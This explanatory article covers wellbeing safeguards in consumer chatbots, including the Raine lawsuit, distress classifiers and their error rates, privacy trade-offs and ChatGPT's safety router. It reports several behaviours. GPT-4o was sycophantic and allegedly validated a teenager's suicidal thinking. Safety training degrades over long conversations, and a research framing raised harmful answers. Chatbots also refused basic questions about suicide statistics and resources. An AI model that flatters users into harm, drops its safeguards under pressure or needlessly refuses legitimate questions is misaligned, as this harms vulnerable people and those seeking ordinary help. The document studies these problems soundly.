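# Wellbeing safeguards in consumer chatbots: rerouting, break reminders and user agency

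## What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Wellbeing safeguards are features of consumer chatbots that change or interrupt a conversation to protect the person having it. A consumer chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers the public in ordinary language on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that as ChatGPT spread, people brought it deeply personal decisions as well as searches, code and drafts, and that some wrote to it during an acute crisis. In August and September 2025, the company announced break reminders, the transfer of some sensitive conversations to a different model, and parental controls. OpenAI also has staff review conversations in which a user plans to hurt someone else, but that is not a wellbeing safeguard in this sense because it protects third parties.

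### How a chatbot product is built

A message to a chatbot passes through several pieces of software, but only one of them, the language model, writes the reply. The model is a network trained on large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Further training gives it habits. Since early 2023, for example, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and use supportive language instead. Models follow such habits most of the time, but no code guarantees that they will.

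The company places its own instructions before the user's words. These set the tone, list things to avoid and are usually hidden from the user. The product then adds the conversation history, which it has to resend each time because the model keeps no memory between replies. Some products also add notes saved from previous conversations. A user may feel that the chatbot knows them, but the model is receiving a file that grows as the conversation continues.

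A layer of software around the model can step in. Some of this software consists of classifiers, models that score a message or a whole conversation for properties such as signs of distress. A score above a set threshold triggers an action. OpenAI has said that its classifiers also check the model's replies and that its product blocks those that go against the safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. A router chooses which model answers, and a timer can prompt a suggestion to take a break. A company can adjust a threshold or a timer without retraining a model, so this layer is often the quickest place to add a safeguard.

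### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though a family had brought a similar one against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot characters, the previous autumn. According to the Raines' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the suit alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fostered a psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him instructions and encouragement. The legal claims are wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

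According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold while the chat continued. The Center, an advocacy group, advised the plaintiffs' lawyers.

OpenAI argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law covered the filing in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had written of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objected that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and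 the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two sides' figures are compatible. If the flags rose tenfold and the replies pointed to help a hundred times, then the software repeatedly detected the danger and responded in the same way while the conversation continued. Most later safeguards are attempts to work out what else it should have done, and when.

By December 2026, no court had settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths that families are suing over, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December, describes the families as still learning the answer. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine suit with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until the courts assigned a judge to oversee the group. Matthew Raine had opposed the grouping and OpenAI had supported it, according to the San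 Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The group has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to the strict standards of product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

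Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California's Adam's Law, on chatbots and children, is named after Adam Raine, as Senator Steve Padilla's office noted in *A Victory for Children*.

The litigation also involves adults. Edelson PC represents the father of a 36-year-old man who died by suicide after conversations with Gemini. The suit alleges that these conversations drew him into a delusional world. An adult has a stronger claim to be left alone than a sixteen-year-old, so a safeguard that is easy to defend for teenagers may be hard to defend for adults.

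### Flattery, reliance and long conversations

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The best-known episode came in late April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it. The company described the updated model as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in the legal publication Lawdragon, 2026). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company then changed how it uses feedback and began work on measuring long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. These changes suggest that the sycophancy came from tuning the model to users' immediate reactions. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model tuned this way will learn to agree.

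This agreement leaves someone drafting a cover letter with a worse letter, but someone losing touch with reality may take it as confirmation. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with curiosity could reinforce the belief, so the company wanted it to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The April update reached users after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot account for his conversations. His parents' complaint is about GPT-4o more generally.

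Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot, or dependence on it, that displaces other relationships or harms daily life. Frequent use alone does not qualify. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In a petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for several of the families blame the chatbot's design, citing humanlike mannerisms, flattery, constant availability, attempts to prolong conversations, and a memory that stores intimate details.

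That list is one side's pleading, but it also shows why reliance is hard to remove by design. Memory saves a user from explaining a divorce again each evening. A person awake at three in the morning may value the chatbot because nobody else is up. A company that removed every feature that could foster dependence would also remove much of what other users come for, so it has reason to intervene in conversations instead. OpenAI has trained its models to steer attached users back towards people. In its sample exchange, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the chatbot replies that it is there to add to what people give and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

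OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that the training was supposed to prevent. OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail. A plausible explanation is that each reply depends on all the text the model receives, and after hundreds of messages most of that text is the conversation itself, with its established tone and accumulated agreement. OpenAI also reported that, separately, its classifiers underestimated how severe some content was and let through replies that the product should have blocked.

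People who rely heavily on a chatbot are among the people the safeguards are meant to protect, but they are also likely to have long conversations, where the safeguards are least dependable.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The estimate came from a new test set, built from real scenarios chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The result is evidence of progress on a hard test, but it does not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, and OpenAI wrote both the test and the description of a good reply. Even experts judge such replies differently; clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

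### How many people are affected

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how often these problems appear among ChatGPT's users. The last column below applies these estimates to the company's August 2025 count of over 700 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
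| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1,050,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total.

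The percentages are so small that measurement error matters a great deal. If a detector wrongly flagged one untroubled user in every thousand, those mistakes alone would outnumber the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter detector would miss more of the people who are at risk. It warned that the estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. The count also leaves out people who are suicidal but write nothing about it.

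The figures are rough estimates of how many users a safeguard might concern. They do not measure harm done by chatbots, because any population of 700 million includes people in crisis, whatever software they use. With that many users, even rare errors, such as missing a user in crisis or intervening when a user is not in crisis, would affect many people.

### What a safeguard does to the user

The most useful way to distinguish safeguards is by how they affect the user. Some change which model answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model in September 2025. This type of model, which works through a problem before replying, applied the safety guidelines more consistently.

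Other safeguards keep the same model but change its response. These include training the model to shift into supportive language, adding a crisis line to a reply, and blocking an answer.

A break reminder pauses the conversation and lets the user decide whether to resume it. The version OpenAI introduced in August 2025 is a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. Repeated notices that the user is talking to an AI system work the same way.

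A time limit stops the conversation, and the user cannot simply dismiss it. Measures of this kind are aimed mainly at minors.

Alerts to a parent or another trusted person fit none of these groups because they act outside the conversation. They usually accompany a safeguard that acts within it.

How noticeable a safeguard is is a poor guide to how much the user loses by it. A change of model may alter every sentence of the answer without the user noticing, while a break reminder is impossible to miss but takes only one click to dismiss.

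### User agency

A safeguard can take away user agency, which has three parts. Choice is the ability to decide how the tool behaves, such as which model answers or whether reminders appear. Knowledge is the ability to find out what the tool is doing, including whether a safeguard has changed the reply. Refusal is the ability to decline an intervention or contest it afterwards.

A safeguard can reduce one part of a user's agency without affecting the others. With an announced time limit, the user is fully informed but can't refuse. If the chatbot switches models silently, the user loses both knowledge and the ability to refuse, because nobody can contest a decision they don't know about. Users can still refuse a break reminder if they can dismiss it, though they lose a little choice if they can't turn the reminders off.

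OpenAI described its aim for personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding", which for adults amounts to a promise to let the user make the final decision. For minors, a parent may make part of that decision. Under the parental controls that Axios described, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can manage how ChatGPT responds. This does not by itself require hiding from the teenager what the settings do.

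## How a system decides that a user is in distress

Apart from timers, most wellbeing safeguards begin with a classifier's score. The score is based only on text and estimates how closely that text resembles examples that people have labelled as signs of risk. Whether the safeguard reaches the right people depends on which text the classifier receives, where its examples come from and how high the company sets the threshold.

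### From text to trigger

The narrowest method scores one message at a time. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested one such tool, an OpenAI moderation service that returns a self-harm score for the text a developer submits. Scoring a single message is quick, but the message's meaning can depend on earlier ones. For example, a question about a common medicine is more worrying if the user has spent the past hour expressing despair.

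Scoring the whole conversation supplies that context. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, runs a small model over active conversations on its Claude.ai site. OpenAI also carries some information from one chat to the next. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specialised model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests on difficult scenarios, these notes and the related training improved safe responses by 39% where signs of suicide or self-harm emerged over several chats. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect how ChatGPT answers someone in a later chat.

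The examples that define distress can come from real users, clinicians or another model. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained its classifier on real usage. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a filter from the health technology company Verily that consists of a language model with detailed written instructions for recognising a crisis.

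A low threshold catches more people at risk but also flags more people who are not. In an audit of its own app, Slingshot had a language model judge 10,000 sessions from September 2025, four times each. If any of the four runs found a possible sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's live classifier had not already caught, the session went to clinicians. They confirmed 45 of the 276 sessions they reviewed, or 16%. For another 10,000 sessions, from December, the company required three of the four runs to agree, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule probably missed few cases in which the chatbot failed to give crisis information to someone who needed it, since clinicians found none among the 318 September sessions that only one or two runs had flagged.

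Anthropic leans towards a low threshold. Its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. That preference is easier to defend because a flag on Claude.ai only brings up a banner with crisis resources, which the user can dismiss for about two hours. A flag can do more in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the router can switch to a different model for parts of a conversation that show acute distress. If an adult has named a trusted contact, or a parent has linked a teenager's account, a serious flag also goes to trained staff, who decide whether to send an alert.

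Companies have disclosed more about what their systems do after detecting distress than about how they detect it. Anthropic's published protocol lists the signs its systems look for but gives no threshold, training data or error rate. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was adjusting its thresholds but did not say what they were. It has published estimates of how common signs of distress are and scores for its models' replies, but neither gives the error rates of its live classifiers.

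The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to publish details of their suicide and self-harm protocols. Krishnan and colleagues note that it also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out that, under such laws, someone still has to decide exactly when a user is expressing suicidal thoughts.

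### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier catches. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it leaves alone. Neither figure reveals how many flags are correct, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of users who really are at risk:

share of flags that are correct = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)(1−c))

Here p is prevalence, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The numerator is the share of all users who are at risk and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are flagged but not at risk.

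The table below sets p to 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It assumes 800 million weekly users and a classifier that catches 90% of cases. The error rates are hypothetical.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk, flagged | 1.08 million | 1.08 million |
| Users at risk, missed | 0.12 million | 0.12 million |
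| Users not at risk, flagged | about 8 million | about 0.8 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 12% | about 57% |

At 99% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags one untroubled user in a hundred. Because there are more than 600 untroubled users for each one at risk, these false flags far outnumber the correct ones. Catching every at-risk user would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 12% to 13%, while cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 57%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

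Whether eight million wrong flags a week is too many depends on what each flag triggers. Showing that many unneeded banners would be a nuisance, but sending that many unneeded alerts to relatives would be far worse, so a company has good reason to set a higher threshold for alerts.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per user. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. In practice, errors probably cluster, because some users, such as crime novelists, will set off the detector more often than others. Clustering means fewer people are affected, but they are interrupted repeatedly.

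Sensitivity tends to be higher per user than per message, because a person in crisis may send several messages that the classifier could flag. OpenAI's estimate of the prevalence of suicidal signs is also three times as high per user as per message, because people in crisis send ordinary messages too.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, measured the accuracy of a detector from the health company Sword Health per conversation and per user message. Per conversation, it flagged 92% of the risky cases (sensitivity) and left 85% of the safe ones unflagged (specificity). Per message, sensitivity fell to 57% and specificity rose to 96%. Late flags explain part of the fall in sensitivity. In about a third of the risky conversations, the detector raised its first flag at least one message later than the psychologists did. The psychologists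 themselves placed the start of the risk more than one message apart in a quarter of the conversations that more than one of them had marked as unsafe.

### What the best tests found

The results of recent tests depend heavily on the test material. The last column of the table applies the formula to each pair of rates, assuming 0.15% prevalence. Its figures are rough because they treat rates per message or per conversation as rates per user.

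| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags at 0.15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily's filter | 794 human-written messages from another dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (Nelson and colleagues) | The same 1,800 messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
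| OpenAI's moderation service | The same 794 messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1% |
| Sword Health's detector (Areias and colleagues) | 400 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 1% |
| Slingshot's language-model judge (Stamatis and colleagues) | 600 real conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 15% |

Verily's filter performed very well on Verily's own messages, but the harmless half of that set concerned matters such as appointments, insurance bills and lab results, so the test mostly showed that the filter can tell crises from routine healthcare questions. The other dataset drew on messages related to mental health, and there the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven. Most messages to a general chatbot resemble the routine questions, so the filter's specificity in everyday use would probably lie between the two results. OpenAI's service had low sensitivity on Verily's messages partly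 because Verily counted abuse, neglect and psychosis as crises, and the service does not cover all of the same categories.

Sword Health's detector missed 9% of the conversations with a risk of self-harm. It raised no false alarms for self-harm, only for harm to others. That is a good result, but 400 conversations are too few to establish the precision that a mass-market product needs. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. With at most 400 cases, that limit is at least 0.75%, or about six million people out of 800 million.

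The Slingshot sample is the most realistic of these tests, since clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from real users without knowing how the software had scored them. They found six with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge flagged all six and five others, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct. But with only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. About 1% of conversations in this mental-health app contained such signs. They are rarer in a general chatbot, so most flags there would be wrong at the same error rates.

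The judge is also an auditing tool, separate from the classifier that protects users in real time. Across the 20,000 audited sessions, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the live classifier had missed, though the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This review excluded sessions that the live classifier had flagged, so the audit does not count that classifier's false positives.

Employees of Verily, Sword Health and Slingshot helped test their own companies' tools. More fundamentally, all these tests are limited because they compare the software's results with clinicians' reading of a text, not with what later happened to the person who wrote it. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

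Grading the severity of a risk is harder than noticing it. Krishnan and colleagues took 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and had a psychiatrist sort them into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt. They scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of true cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but only 0.395 across all four, because it put too many posts in the worst category. A language model following written criteria reached 0.562, though the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the criteria, which may have raised the score.

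The levels matter because they call for different responses. Someone who writes "I wish I wasn't here" may need a conversation and a plan for staying safe, while someone who has chosen a method and a time needs urgent care. A product that cannot tell them apart will overreact to the first person or do too little for the second.

### Signs that detectors miss

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) looked for missed cases by simulating conversations. One language model played a patient whose distress and trust rose or fell with each reply, and it talked to three openly available mental-health chatbots. A search program tried different ways of continuing each conversation, such as having the patient disclose more or show resistance, and pursued those that led to failures. Another model labelled the failures.

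All three chatbots offered suitable crisis resources for 85% to 92% of 50 explicit prompts, but they failed when a simulated patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. In one exchange, the patient said that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot replied that such feelings were painful and understandable but did not check whether the patient was in danger.

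The search found 67 distinct failures, including 15 missed crises. Because it was designed to find failures, these counts do not measure how often real users would meet them. The chatbots were also much smaller than the leading commercial models. When the researchers checked the labelling model on missed crises, 82% of its labels were correct, and it found 74% of the cases that human raters had marked.

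Chatbots may also fail to recognise suicidal euphemisms, such as Chandra and colleagues' examples "I'm ready to go home" and "I want to sleep forever". The meaning of these phrases varies with culture and context, and a test that uses only explicit English sentences will not reveal the problem. In Verily's dataset, 91% of the crisis messages were explicit and all were in English.

Some users invent their own code. One person told Ash that shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When they later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the messages correctly and gave crisis resources, presumably because it could draw on the earlier explanation.

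Chandra and colleagues recommend combining signals from many turns and lowering the threshold for users whose history suggests a higher risk. This should catch more indirect disclosures, but it would also penalize users who once confided suicidal thoughts by giving them more false alarms afterwards.

### Why fiction, jokes and grief resemble risk

Harmless and dangerous messages can contain the same words but differ in the writer's purpose, which may not appear in the text. A novelist may draft a farewell letter for a character, an office worker may write that a meeting made them want to die, a widow may say she wants to be with her husband again, and a nursing student may ask which patients are most likely to attempt suicide.

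A user's stated purpose proves little, because anyone can claim to be writing fiction or doing research. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, harmful answers generally became more common. If a detector ignored everything labelled as fiction or research, a person in crisis could easily avoid detection by adding such a label.

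Grief is difficult to assess because it can explain why a widow's message sounds suicidal, but she may also be in danger. Krishnan and colleagues point out that bereavement can push someone towards suicide very quickly.

Checking each flag before acting on it can reduce these mistakes. In Sword Health's design, a small classifier scans every message together with the conversation so far. A reasoning model then checks only the flagged messages for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events without present danger. This second check can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover cases the classifier missed.

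Anthropic's systems deliberately look for fiction centred on suicide and for users seeking advice on how to help someone else. A novelist writing about suicide may find the crisis banner on Claude.ai irrelevant, but the detector has worked as Anthropic intended. A published false positive rate would therefore mean little without the company's definition of a correct flag.

Excessive caution can keep chatbots from answering academic questions. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reviews studies in which Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT would not name online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. These were chatbot responses rather than classifier flags, but they involve the same confusion between topic and risk.

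Newer models answer more questions directly. In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, three versions of GPT-5 directly answered every question that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Gemini 3 Flash answered about half and Ash about 5%. But one of the GPT-5 versions, GPT-5.1, also directly answered 79% of the high-risk questions, while Ash directly answered none of them.

### What scanning costs in privacy

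To find the 0.15% of users who may be suicidal, a detector has to score the conversations of the other 99.85% too. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and fears that they have told nobody else, and the detector uses these disclosures to judge their mental health. Users who know about the scanning may write less openly. That could defeat its purpose, because they may hide suicidal thoughts that the chatbot might otherwise have responded to by pointing them to help.

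The usual reply is that detection can run without any human reading the messages. Software has to process every message anyway to answer it, and a classifier that only displays a banner need not show the text to anyone. Anthropic states that it does not send conversations to the helplines in its banner, and that using or ignoring them does not affect the user's account. The reply is convincing for a measure this mild, because the classifier is just one more program handling text that another program already handles.

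The case for flagging users on uncertain signs is weaker when a flag can lead to an alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff review each serious case before the company notifies an adult user's chosen contact. The adult has opted in and the contact receives no transcript, but a stranger may still read the conversation during review. Staff also review cases before OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents, and OpenAI accepts that it may raise an alarm when there is no real danger.

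One reason to involve people is that classifiers are unreliable. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, OpenAI justifies human review because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. The company limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. But if staff reviewed every flag from the illustrative classifier with 99% specificity, they would open the conversations of eight million people a week who were not in distress. Human review is therefore workable only for a small number of cases that have passed a much stricter threshold.

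Somebody also has to read conversations to check whether the detection works. Slingshot's clinicians reviewed more than 300 flagged sessions and another 600 chosen at random. Without such checks, nobody would know how many cases the classifier misses. Researchers can use simulated conversations instead, but they learn less about real users that way.

Better detection can also require storing more information. To notice someone hinting at suicide over several weeks, a company has to keep some record of those conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, since ChatGPT keeps short notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say how long ChatGPT keeps the notes or mention any way for users to read or correct them.

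## Handing a sensitive message to a different model

When ChatGPT classifies a message as sensitive, its router can send it to a model the user did not choose. OpenAI announced the plan in early September 2025, but later that month users found out for themselves that the switching had begun.

### One message through the router

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber in late September 2025 has chosen GPT-4o and is talking about work. She then writes that she has barely slept and that nothing feels worth doing. The router checks this message before any model replies. If it flags the message as sensitive, a different model replies in the same window. Otherwise, GPT-4o replies. The router also checks her next message, so if she asks what to cook for dinner, GPT-4o will probably answer.

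Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) republished on his blog. According to Turley, sensitive messages go to either a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed for them. Each switch lasts for only one message, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

The product resends the conversation with each message, so when it switches models for one message, the substitute presumably reads everything GPT-4o has written, and GPT-4o later reads the substitute's reply. One careful reply may therefore improve the ones after it, but two hundred earlier affectionate messages may also pull the substitute's reply towards their tone.

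It also makes disclosure on request less useful than it sounds. If the subscriber asks which model she is talking to, her question is a new message, so GPT-4o may answer and correctly name itself even though a substitute wrote the reply she was wondering about. Turley did not say whether the model answering such a question can see which model wrote the previous reply.

### From a slow model to a fast one

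The router existed before OpenAI used it for safety. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with software that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the conversation. It worked unevenly at first. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of a company that sells AI sales software, told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI said soon after the launch that it had fixed some buggy routing.

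On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. It would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, these models had followed the safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to talk out of them. OpenAI trains them with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the safety rules before it answers.

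Reasoning takes time, however, so a person in distress has to wait for the reply. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, to better recognise and respond to distress. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the updated model handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, the router sent such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected another non-reasoning model or Auto, the setting that lets ChatGPT choose the model. Users who had picked a reasoning model apparently stayed with it.

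This change also made people who had deliberately chosen an older model the most likely to notice a switch. A sensitive message moved someone using GPT-4o to a different model, while chats already running on GPT-5 Instant stayed on it.

OpenAI could also have made GPT-4o's sensitive replies safer by retraining or withdrawing the model. Retraining might have altered the replies users valued across all conversations. OpenAI had already tried withdrawing GPT-4o in August, but reversed the decision within days. Rerouting was in principle the narrowest of the three options because it replaced GPT-4o only for flagged messages, but it became broader the more harmless messages the router flagged.

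### What the substitute does differently

Older safety training taught models to judge a request and then either answer it or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, calls this approach brittle, because the same question can come from people with very different purposes. GPT-5's training instead focuses on whether the reply is safe. The model is trained to help as much as it can without including anything harmful. OpenAI calls such a reply a safe completion.

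In training, the model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written policies. It then practises writing replies and receives a score for each one. Unsafe content lowers the score in proportion to how serious it is. Helpful content raises the score, so a useful, safe reply scores better than a needless refusal. Indirect help also counts, such as pointing the user to a safer way of getting what they need.

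Suppose a user asks for help wording a farewell letter and the conversation suggests that they mean to kill themselves. A flat refusal would end the exchange. With a safe completion, the model would decline to write the letter but could respond to the feelings behind it, ask whether the user is in immediate danger and offer to help them write to someone they trust.

In the paper's comparison with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. Those results do not directly concern people in distress, but in May 2026 OpenAI described its handling of suicide and self-harm as an extension of the same approach. The model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest cautiously where it can. Together, this approach and better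 recognition of earlier warning signs raised safe responses by 50% in the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Safe completions also address a complaint about older safeguards. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm, because a distressed person who has been confiding in a chatbot may take a sudden scripted reply as rejection. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a model that keeps talking avoids the worst form of this rejection.

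The substitute model is also less likely to agree with users. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user believes that aircraft over their house are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then guides the user through a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a friend, gives a crisis line and asks what feels most frightening. OpenAI wrote this approach into its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition of the spec extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting users' ties to other people.

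Silently switching models could backfire with this user. Someone who fears that outside forces are interfering with their mind may notice that the chatbot suddenly sounds different, and they would be right that somebody had changed something without telling them. That could make the reassurance harder to believe.

### How much better the newer model is

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the safety documentation for the model, compares the default model of 15 August with the update that replaced it on 3 October. Another language model graded the replies. The share that did not break OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about emotional reliance.

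OpenAI built both tests, like its test of long conversations, around cases that its models did not yet handle well. The August scores therefore do not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of everyday conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

The October scores may overstate the new model's improvement for a related reason. OpenAI uses its guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to track its progress. A model that has learned to follow those guides should score well when another model grades it by them, even if the guides are wrong about what helps people.

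OpenAI also estimated how often poor replies occurred in real use, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. The table compares these measures.

| Type of conversation | Automated score, August model | Automated score, October model | Estimated fall in poor replies in real use since August | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
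|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 | 0.926 | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.77 | 0.91 | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to rerouting because they compare the new model with GPT-4o, which many rerouted users had chosen. Clinicians rated the new model clearly better, but by a smaller margin than the automated scores might suggest. In hard conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the new model gave about six poor replies for every ten from GPT-4o. The automated scores compare it with the August version of GPT-5 instead, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

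None of these measures tracks what happens to users after they get a reply. A reply that satisfies a clinician may comfort the user or send them to another chatbot that agrees with them. The tests also don't evaluate the router. They use conversations that OpenAI already knew to be difficult, so they can't show how many difficult messages the router misses or how many ordinary ones it diverts.

Switching models for an ordinary message brings little of this benefit and may make answers slightly less accurate. On a quiz of short factual questions, the October model was right 44% of the time, down from 46%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

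### What one user's 48 exchanges revealed

The best-known evidence about what triggered the router came from a user. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT the day after another user posted on X about the hidden switching. Technical data attached to the replies showed whether the automatic switcher was on and which model had answered. For some messages, the data listed "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented.

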